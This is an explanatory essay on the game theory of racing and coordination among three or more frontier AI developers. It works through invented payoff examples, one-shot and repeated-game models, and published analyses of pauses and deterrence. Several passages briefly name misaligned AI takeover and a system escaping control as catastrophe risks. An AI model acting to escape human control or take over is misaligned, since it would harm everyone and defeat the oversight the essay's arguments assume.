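# Deterrence and coordination among three or more AI developers

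## Why several developers may all race when each would prefer that none did

A small number of companies train the world's most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Each of these developers gains by being early because customers and investors go to whoever has the best model. Speed also leaves less time to keep a new system secure and under human control, and if such a system did catastrophic damage, it would harm others besides the company that built it. Researchers therefore ask whether anything can keep developers, and the states behind them, from unsafe training runs, meaning frontier training runs that a developer starts or continues without the safeguards that the developers would want all of them to have. Two possible answers are deterrence, which would leave whoever races worse off for doing so, and coordination, which would get everyone to hold back together.

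People inside the companies describe the problem similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure against slowing down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." These accounts come from people who chose to sign, and employees of a company that is racing have some reason to blame its rivals. Still, theorists have studied the situation they describe for three quarters of a century.

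### The prisoner's dilemma and some terms

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model, the prisoner's dilemma, goes back to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Police hold two members of a gang in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, he goes free and his partner serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each prisoner therefore serves a year less by testifying, whether his partner stays silent (zero years instead of one) or testifies (two instead of three). So both testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

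Put two developers in the cells. To restrain is to accept delay for the sake of safety, and to race is to go as fast as possible. If racing pays each of them more whatever the other does, both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. (Whether the real contest has payoffs of this shape is a matter of dispute.)

The outcome in which both developers race is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Two developers are in one if whichever slowed down would merely lose its customers to the other. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and two players who changed course together might both gain a great deal. This makes agreements to slow down attractive, but they are hard to keep because either developer could take the other's customers by racing while the other slows down. To *defect* is to race after agreeing to slow down.

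*Deterrence* means keeping someone from an act by threatening a penalty that outweighs what they would gain from it. A government practises it when it warns that any developer caught skipping agreed safety tests will lose access to advanced chips. The threat has to be *credible*, meaning that whoever makes it will want to carry it out when the time comes, or will be bound to. If a developer threatened to withdraw its own best-selling model if a rival started an unsafe training run, the rival could safely ignore the threat, because carrying it out would mostly hurt the developer that made it.

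A *sanction* is a penalty that others, such as rivals, customers, suppliers or governments, impose on a developer that races. For example, a cloud company might stop renting computers to a developer after an unsafe run. A *commitment* is a step that a player takes in advance to bind its own later choice. A developer could commit itself by handing control of its training chips to an outside inspector who releases them only after safety tests. Issuing a press release would not bind it in this way. A *conditional commitment* is a binding promise to restrain if named others, or a stated number of others, do so too, as when a developer signs a contract to halt its largest training runs once two named rivals have signed the same contract.

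### Who the developers are

The race is easiest to think about with two developers, and some observers think two is about the right number. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter essay comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, called the frontier "a two-horse race". The Epoch Capabilities Index supports this description. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into this single score, and the two companies' best public models were level at about 174 in late November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index.

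Other rankings put different developers first. Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places in Arena's overall ranking for November 23–29, a Meta model had the same score as Google's third, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month to take first place on a composite index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Google was close even on Epoch's own index in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, behind one newer Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

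Rank matters less here than Parekh's phrase suggests, because a training run can endanger everyone even if the company behind it isn't in first place. If the leader can build something dangerous today, a developer a few months behind can probably build it a few months from now, and an agreement that excludes that developer would leave that risk in place. On this view, there are well over two players. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used by leading developers cover five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* analyzes six leading Chinese AI firms, which together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi all had models in at least one of Arena's late-November rankings.

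One way to measure how close developers are is by how long each leading model stays ahead. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

The 17 new leading models did not always bring a change of company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other, which kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and it estimates that a stricter count would moderately lengthen several of the leads. Even so, a developer that paused for two months while its rivals continued would run a serious risk of finding one of them ahead when it resumed. Releases came even closer together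 in November 2026. By the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, and Alibaba released one in between.

The followers are also months behind, rather than years. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each measures. Stanford's researchers drew on Arena, where users vote for the answers they like, while Epoch's index uses tests with right and wrong answers. Such tests seem the better guide to what dangerous people could do with a model.

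Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, also limit what the leading companies could achieve through mutual restraint, because part of what they held back would soon be available from somebody else. The best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back, and the people who download them can train them further.

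### An invented example with three developers

A small example makes the problem easier to check. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured their real counterparts.

Each of *N* developers chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, whether to race or to restrain. Racing brings a developer a private gain *v*, but it also lowers every developer's payoff, including its own, by *h*, because it adds to the risk of a disaster that would hit them all. If *k* developers race, each racer therefore gets *v* − *kh* and each developer that restrains gets −*kh*. Let there be three developers, A, B and C, with *v* = 3 and *h* = 2.

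| Developers that race | Each racer gets | Each restrainer gets | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Two | −1 | −4 | −6 |
| All three | −3 | – | −9 |

Racing leaves A better off by exactly 1 whatever B and C do. If both restrain, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. If one of them races, A gets −2 by restraining and −1 by racing. If both race, A gets −4 by restraining and −3 by racing. The difference is always *v* − *h* = 1 because A's decision to race brings A a gain of 3 and harms A by only 2. It also harms B and C by 2 each, but A's payoff does not include those losses. The group as a whole loses 3 each time one more developer races.

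B and C face the same arithmetic, so all three race and each ends up with −3, whereas each would have had 0 if all had restrained. This is an *N-person prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which racing gives each player a higher payoff whatever the others do, yet all are worse off when all race than when all restrain. With payoffs of this form, the dilemma arises whenever *v* is greater than *h* and smaller than *N* times *h*, and the only equilibrium is that everyone races.

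Adding players changes some things and leaves others alone. With two developers and the same *v* and *h*, a general race leaves each with −1. With three it leaves each with −3, and with five it would be −7. The temptation to race stays at 1 throughout. So in this example a larger group has more to gain from an agreement while each member's reason to break it is exactly as strong as before. (That depends on assuming that the fifth racer adds as much risk as the first, which may well be false.)

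Three developers, unlike two, can reach a partial agreement. Suppose A and B restrain while C races. C, which has promised nothing, does best, and A and B get −2 each, which is still better than the −3 they would get in a general race. A pair within a group of three can thus have a reason to hold back together even when the third developer will not. With only two developers, one that restrains while the other races also gets −2, but it would get −1 if it raced too. The pair's agreement is fragile, because if A quits and races, A gets −1 instead of −2.

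Suppose A threatens to race if anyone else races and promises to restrain if nobody does. B and C will believe the threat, since A does better by racing whatever they do. For the same reason, if the developers play the game only once, B and C have no grounds to believe the promise.

A sanction works differently because it changes the payoffs. If every developer that races is certain to lose a further 2, racing yields 1 less than restraint, so all three choose restraint. Any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. The example leaves out who imposes the penalty, what they give up to do so, whether they can see who is racing, and whether they can penalize all three developers or only A and B.

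The model also assumes that developers are identical, though real ones differ in money, position and how seriously they take the danger. It has them choose only once, while real developers make new decisions with every AI model and can see some of what the others did last time.

### The question and the evidence

Can threats, sanctions or promises move three or more developers from −3 each towards 0, and does what works for two still work for more? Mathematical models can establish what follows from a given set of payoffs, including when the game repeats, when sanctions reach only some players, or when players can bind themselves, but they can't establish what the payoffs are. Experiments with people, and more recently with language models, test whether players behave as the models predict, though no participant risks a catastrophe or a trillion-dollar company. Cartels, arms treaties and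 environmental treaties involved real stakes and real cheating, but they only partly resemble AI development. The closest evidence is what AI developers and governments have done since 2023, including their recent pauses and pledges, though this covers only a few years.

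## What one-shot models say about three or more developers

The race between A, B and C in the invented example is a prisoner's dilemma because of the numbers chosen for it. Different numbers would make it a different game, and in some of those games the developers would need no threats or sanctions. The simplest way to see which numbers matter is to use one-shot models, in which each developer chooses once and cannot react to the others.

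### Which game the developers are playing

The invented example is a prisoner's dilemma only when *v*, the private gain from racing, is between *h*, the harm that each racer does to every developer, and *N* times *h*. With three developers and *h* = 2, the game can take three forms, depending on *v*.

| Private gain from racing | What happens | Name |
|---|---|---|
| *v* below 2 | Each restrains, even if the others race | Restraint is dominant |
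| *v* between 2 and 6 | All race, and all would prefer that none did | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *v* above 6 | All race, and all prefer this to general restraint | Deadlock |

If restraint is dominant, the developers don't need an agreement, and in a deadlock none of them wants one. (The public might want one very much, but would have to impose it.)

Adding a developer moves the upper boundary but not the lower one. For example, suppose *v* = 5. With two developers, a general race gives each of them 5 − 4 = 1, so they are in a deadlock and content to race. With three, it gives each of them 5 − 6 = −1, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would all be better off if none of them raced.

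In all of these games, A does the same thing whatever B and C do. That fits badly with a contest in which people say they race because their rivals do. Suppose instead that racing mainly protects a developer from losing customers, so it is worth 3 if somebody else is racing but only 1 if nobody else is. The only payoff that changes is that of a developer racing alone, which falls from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. A now does better to restrain if B and C both restrain, and to race if either of them races.

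This game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others. It has two equilibria, one in which all three developers restrain and get 0, and one in which all three race and get −3. An agreement to restrain would need no penalties, because no developer would gain by breaking it alone.

Restraint would require trust, though, and A needs more trust in each rival when it has more of them. Racing lowers A's payoff by 1 if all its rivals restrain and raises it by 1 if any of them races, so A should restrain only if it thinks it more likely than not that all of them will. With one rival, A has to be 50% sure that the rival will restrain. If rivals decide independently, A has to be 71% sure of each when there are two and 84% sure of each when there are four.

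### The case for a stag hunt

Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mostly on whether a developer or state would still want to race if it knew that nobody else would.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state would hold back from racing if it believed its rival would hold back too. They borrow two premises from people who want the United States to race. The first is that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states care above all about survival. On those premises, a state that races invites a preventive attack from rivals who foresee that advantage. It also risks losing control of a system that could defeat any army, including its own. Even if it avoided both dangers, the few people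 in charge of the system would have the same power over their fellow citizens as over the enemy.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A state that defects alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reads their table with the column player's payoff first in each cell, which fits their argument.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect. A third state would make cooperation a little harder. If one defector is enough to ruin cooperation for everybody, each state needs to think there is more than a one-in-three chance that each of the other two will cooperate.

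This result depends on the expected payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman write that a non-negligible probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer that neither builds superintelligence. That follows only if the disaster is also bad enough compared with the prize.

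Let *G* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that whoever builds the system first causes one. If every other developer restrains itself, racing has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD*, and restraining has a value of 0. Mutual restraint therefore holds without enforcement if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on the number of developers or on how bad it would be to lose.

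So anyone who thinks that human extinction is a real possibility, and that it would be much worse than winning would be good, should find a stag hunt plausible. But each developer uses its own estimate of *p*. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and A puts *p* at 30%, B at 15% and C at 5%. A and B would hold back if everyone else did. C would race regardless, and then A and B would have to consider racing to protect themselves. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is as optimistic as C and gives the others this reason to race.

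Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If only one of two states races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. They object that racing is more dangerous than its advocates allow. The catastrophes they list, from a takeover by misaligned AI to preventive war, rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers.

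Their matrix becomes a stag hunt only if the 4 falls below 3. The doubts about domination seem more useful here, because a smaller prize lowers the 4 and also makes the outcome less terrible for the state that gets 0. Additional catastrophic risk lowers the 4 too, but it harms the state that stayed behind just as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race. That is plausible, but a one-shot game can't represent it, because nobody sees a rival's choice in time to respond. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

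*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the type of game two states are playing depends on the harm a catastrophe would do. Each state chooses either to pause, which makes its system completely safe, or to race, which improves its chances of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If the multiple is above about 1.6, each state will pause provided that the other does. If it is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between the two thresholds the game is a stag hunt, and below 1.6 both states race.

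This changes when one state has a clear lead. If its advantage is large enough that it would win 88% of the time if both paused, it is willing to join a pause however mild a catastrophe would be. The laggard, which can hope to win only by cutting corners on safety, will join only if a catastrophe would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more players to future work, but they expect a pause to be harder in them. The laggard's reluctance suggests one reason. Frontier AI has one leader at a time and several companies behind it, and an agreement covering them all would have to satisfy those with the most to gain from catching up.

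Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause may be closer than people assume, because open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 show growing concern about AI. But none of these shows that a government considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as a victory is good.

### If somebody will build it anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In his model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether rivals race, even if it would destroy all of them.

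Two states compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *a* the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*aV* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SaV* − (1 − *a*)*D*

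The term with *D* is the same in the payoffs from leading and following, so it cancels when a state compares them, and each state wants to deploy first as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*a*). But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *a*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*a*), which does depend on *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because states there race to deploy a system from which even the winner expects a loss.

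Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is 1, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the winner takes everything. Each state then wants to be first once the system is worth 1.25. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, deployment makes sense for the leader only if the system is worth more than 6.25. If the loss is 40, the system must be worth more than 11.25. Doubling the loss therefore widens the suicide region but doesn't slow the race.

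The algebra is right, but it rests on strong assumptions. Tan compares leading only with following, not with nobody deploying, so one of the two states deploys whatever happens. He also assumes that the risk is the same whichever state deploys, and that a second system adds nothing to it. Safety improves with time in his model, but he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment. If one state's waiting delayed the first deployment, everyone would be safer, and *D* would matter again. In the example with A, B and C, the harm never cancels, because each developer that joins the race adds another 2. If each added 4, a developer with 3 to gain would stay out even while the others raced.

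Tan himself considers the case where the risk depends on who wins. If a state believes that its own system is likelier to be aligned than its rival's, the advantage of leading increases by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose, using the numbers above, that a state gives itself an 85% chance of success and its rival 80%. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, this belief adds 1 to the advantage of leading. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would want to be first even with a system worth almost nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Every developer can believe that it is the safest, even though at most one can be right. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival safer would have a reason to let the rival win, and the reason would grow with *D*.

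The catastrophe is decisive in Katzke and Futerman's argument and irrelevant in Tan's mostly because they describe different situations. The case for a stag hunt concerns what a state does if all the others hold back, and Tan's result concerns what it does if at least one doesn't. Both situations can arise in a stag hunt, so both arguments can be correct. Tan makes a similar distinction between his model and one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He writes that their model covers the choice before the race begins, while his covers a race already under way.

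The number of developers therefore matters. Tan asserts that the cancellation holds with more than two players and leaves the formal treatment to later work. On his assumptions, it does hold. Having more developers also makes it more realistic to assume that somebody will deploy anyway, because one developer's restraint prevents a catastrophe only if all the others hold back too.

### What one more developer does

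*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, on a continuous scale. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster. The paper finds that the danger can increase with more teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about how far the others have got. Roussel and colleagues point out that, in this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat by a rival. This makes taking risks more attractive than it would be if a disaster meant extinction.

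Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, derived the effect of numbers exactly. Their developers race through *W* rounds towards a prize *B* and share a smaller benefit *b* in every round. A safe developer pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of an accident that wipes out its winnings. There is also a probability *f* in each round that outsiders discover the unsafe developers, who then earn nothing for that round. If *m* of the *N* developers are safe and at least one is not, a round pays:

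- Safe: −*c* + (1 − *f*)*b*/(*m* + *s*(*N* − *m*)) + *fb*/*m*
- Unsafe: (1 − *f*)*sb*/(*m* + *s*(*N* − *m*))

If all developers are safe, each gets *b*/*N* − *c* and a share of the final prize worth *B*/(*NW*) per round, averaged over the race. If any are unsafe, only they share the prize, which is then worth *sB*/(*W*(*N* − *m*)) per round to each of them, before allowing for accidents.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than assuming that developers calculate, and asked which behaviour spreads. When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*. When *p* is between the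 two thresholds, the population drifts towards unsafe behaviour even though everyone would gain from safety.

Only the upper threshold depends on *N*. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the lower threshold is 33%, and the upper one is 78% for two developers, 88% for three and 94% for five. The dilemma covers a wider range as *N* grows because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the whole prize from the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe one.

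If the prize is far away and the earnings in each round matter most, more developers also raise the lower threshold. All of them pay for safety, and they share a benefit that doesn't grow, so general safety can be worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *N* times *c*. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes have to encourage risk. This should not be carried over to frontier AI without care, because an accident in the model costs the players at most what they have won. A variant lets it destroy the winnings of safe rivals too, which leaves the thresholds for a close prize unchanged, since safe developers that lose to an unsafe one have hardly anything to lose. Nobody outside the race suffers at all. (Han's later work adds sanctions and binding commitments.)

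In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model developers that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a developer's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more developers share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

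They also find that developers expect to gain from achieving AGI below a critical market size, but above it they expect to lose and race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's reasoning is the same, but here the number of competitors determines when it leads to a race that nobody wants. The invented example has a crude version of this threshold, since with *v* = 5 and *h* = 2, developers gain from a general race if there are two of them and lose if there are three.

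The critical size also matters for limits on computing power. Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. When there are fewer developers than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers put some of the resources into safety, so a cap on chips could increase risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time by modeling a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Going slower leaves more time to learn how to make later models safe. A catastrophe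 at any developer ruins all of them, and developers that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize.

| Developers | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

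The common rule sets one research share for all developers, at the level that is best for them jointly. It differs so much from the race because a racing developer requires a much larger reduction in hazard to accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, the month has to lower the accumulated hazard by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which developers discount the future, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For a racing developer, the threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With three developers, this is about 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the chance to take the prize from the other two.

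The two causes of racing strengthen each other. If the prize went to a developer by lottery, so that speed no longer helped, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still helped but each developer counted all the hazard it created, the chance would fall to 33%. Safety rules alone would lower it less. In Gan's model, when every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the developers put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still about 54%.

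In the model, developers would slow to the pace set by the common rule even without that rule if they all published their findings about capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would bear the full hazard of its own research. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

The 18 months in this model are an assumption, which Gan takes, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that three racing developers spend half their computing power on research. The model adds the comparison between racing and following the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a smaller but still large gain. A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete stop, and it is hard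 to imagine developers keeping to it for years. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, it can lower the risk only from 75% to 47%.

### Why the models disagree about numbers

In most of the cases these models cover, having more developers leads to a worse result for the group. Whether each developer also races harder varies between models and depends on what happens to the total risk when a developer joins.

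In the invented example, each racer adds a harm of 2 to everybody, so the total harm grows with the number of racers and the temptation to race stays the same. Suppose instead that a general race always does a total harm of 6, with each racer causing an equal share, and that *v* is 2.5. With two developers, each would cause a harm of 3, which is more than it would gain, so it holds back. Adding a third developer reduces each one's share of the harm to 2, which is less than it would gain, so all three race.

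The figures for racing developers in the table above rest on this second assumption. Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant, for a given research share, however many developers there are. He also tries giving each developer its own fixed hazard. The incentive to race is then strongest with three developers, and by his formula it is no stronger with five than with two. Developers may therefore slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five developers, because more systems could fail.

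The right assumption depends on the danger. If the first very capable system determines the outcome, as in Tan's model, an extra developer adds little risk directly and matters mainly because it makes the others hurry. If any developer's system could escape control, each unsafe training run is a separate chance of disaster, and assuming a fixed hazard for each developer seems more accurate.

The effect of adding a developer also depends on whether it brings new resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, which resembles researchers leaving a large company to start a rival that competes for the same chips. Gan gives each additional developer its own computing power, as if a government had built new data centres for it.

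### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI could also slow down alone and hope that the others follow. According to UChicago News, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well.

Gan finds that when one of *N* developers slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer will have whether it wins or not. With two developers that number is zero, so the rival always slows. With three the prize has to be more than three times as large, with four more than eight times, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. The likely reason for the difference is that a developer whose only rival drops back is already winning and gains little by hurrying,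 whereas when one of several rivals drops back, the contest among the rest becomes closer.

A drastic slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe more than a slight one. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of the one the common rule would achieve if it bound all three.

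A joint pledge would do no better in a one-shot game. At the pace of the common rule, another month of delay lowers the hazard by 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that a racing developer would need to accept the delay, so each of the three would gain by breaking the pledge.

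## What repeated-game models say about the threat to resume racing

A pledge to restrain fails in a one-shot game because a developer that breaks it faces no later consequences. Real developers face the same choice with every new model. If C breaks a pledge this month, A and B can respond next month, and C knows that when it decides. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game many times and can react to earlier rounds. Restraint can then hold without an outside enforcer, provided each developer expects the others to resume racing if it does.

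### How the threat works

In the simplest arrangement of this kind, the *grim trigger*, everyone holds back until somebody races, and from then on everyone races forever. Whether this deters anyone depends on the *discount factor* δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. If δ is 0.9 and a period is a month, a payoff a year from now counts for 28% as much as the same payoff today.

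Suppose A, B and C play the invented example every month, with *v* = 3 and *h* = 2. While all restrain, C gets 0 each month. If C races, it gets *v* − *h* = 1 in the first month. After that everybody races, and C gets *v* − *Nh* = −3 every month. In today's terms, racing is worth:

(*v* − *h*) − (*Nh* − *v*) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + ...) = (*v* − *h*) − (*Nh* − *v*) × δ/(1 − δ)

C has no reason to race if this is zero or less. Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms that contain δ gives the condition:

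δ ≥ (*v* − *h*)/((*N* − 1)*h*)

With three developers, the right-hand side is 1/(2 × 2), or 1/4, so C will hold back even if it cares only a quarter as much about next month as about this one.

The threat is also credible, because in this example a developer always does better by racing once the others race.

Detection may take longer than a month, though. If the *detection lag* is *L* months, C races alone and collects 1 a month for *L* months, instead of for just one month, before A and B notice and respond. By the same steps as before, restraint holds if δ^*L* ≥ (*v* − *h*)/((*N* − 1)*h*). If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.254 for a lag of 13 months and 0.229 for a lag of 14, so restraint among three developers holds for lags of up to 13 months.

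That is a long time in an industry where the median lead on Epoch AI's index has been about seven weeks. The figure also depends on invented payoffs. If C gained 3 a month from racing alone instead of 1, and still lost 3 a month in a general race, the longest lag would be six months.

### Why a cartel gets harder with numbers and this example gets easier

Economists usually expect collusion to become harder as the number of firms grows. Suppose a cartel of *N* firms keeps prices high and splits a monthly profit of *M* equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns *M* instead of *M*/*N*, until the others notice and start a price war that eliminates everyone's profit. If they take a month to respond, keeping prices high is at least as profitable as undercutting when (*M*/*N*)/(1 − δ) is at least *M*, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 1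 − 1/*N*.

| Number of players | Lowest δ, invented race | Lowest δ, cartel | Longest lag at δ = 0.9, race | Longest lag at δ = 0.9, cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three | 1/4 | 2/3 | 13 months | 3 months |
| Five | 1/8 | 4/5 | 19 months | 2 months |

In a cartel, a new member gives every other member one more firm to take customers from and shrinks the share that a cheater would lose in a price war. In the hypothetical race, a new developer leaves the gain from cheating at 1 but makes the punishment worse, because a general race would have one more racer.

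The result for the race depends on each racer adding the same harm. If a general race instead does a fixed total harm of 6, shared equally among the racers, two developers can sustain restraint at any discount factor, but three need at least 1/4 and five need at least 3/8. The gain from racing might also grow with the number of rivals, as it does in Gan's model, where a faster developer takes the prize from all the others. Commercial competition between AI developers looks much like the cartel in this respect, while the danger of accidents looks more like the invented race. So the table doesn't show whether a fifth developer would make restraint easier or harder to sustain.

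### What the folk theorem allows

The grim trigger is only one of many arrangements that repetition can support. The general results are called *folk theorems* because game theorists knew the original one before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version that covers many players. Each player's minimum is the worst payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If players are patient enough, any feasible set of payoffs that gives every player more than this minimum can arise in equilibrium, subject to a condition that matters when there are three or more players.

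In the invented example the minimum is −3, since a developer can always race and get at least that. General restraint, which gives everyone 0, is therefore possible. So is an arrangement in which C races every month while A and B hold back, which gives C 1 and the other two −2 each. If A starts racing too, it gets −1 for a month, but then B also races and A gets −3 every month after that. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, A gains nothing by racing. Endless racing by all three is also an equilibrium. Because the theorem allows all these outcomes, it shows that restraint is possible but can't predict that it will happen.

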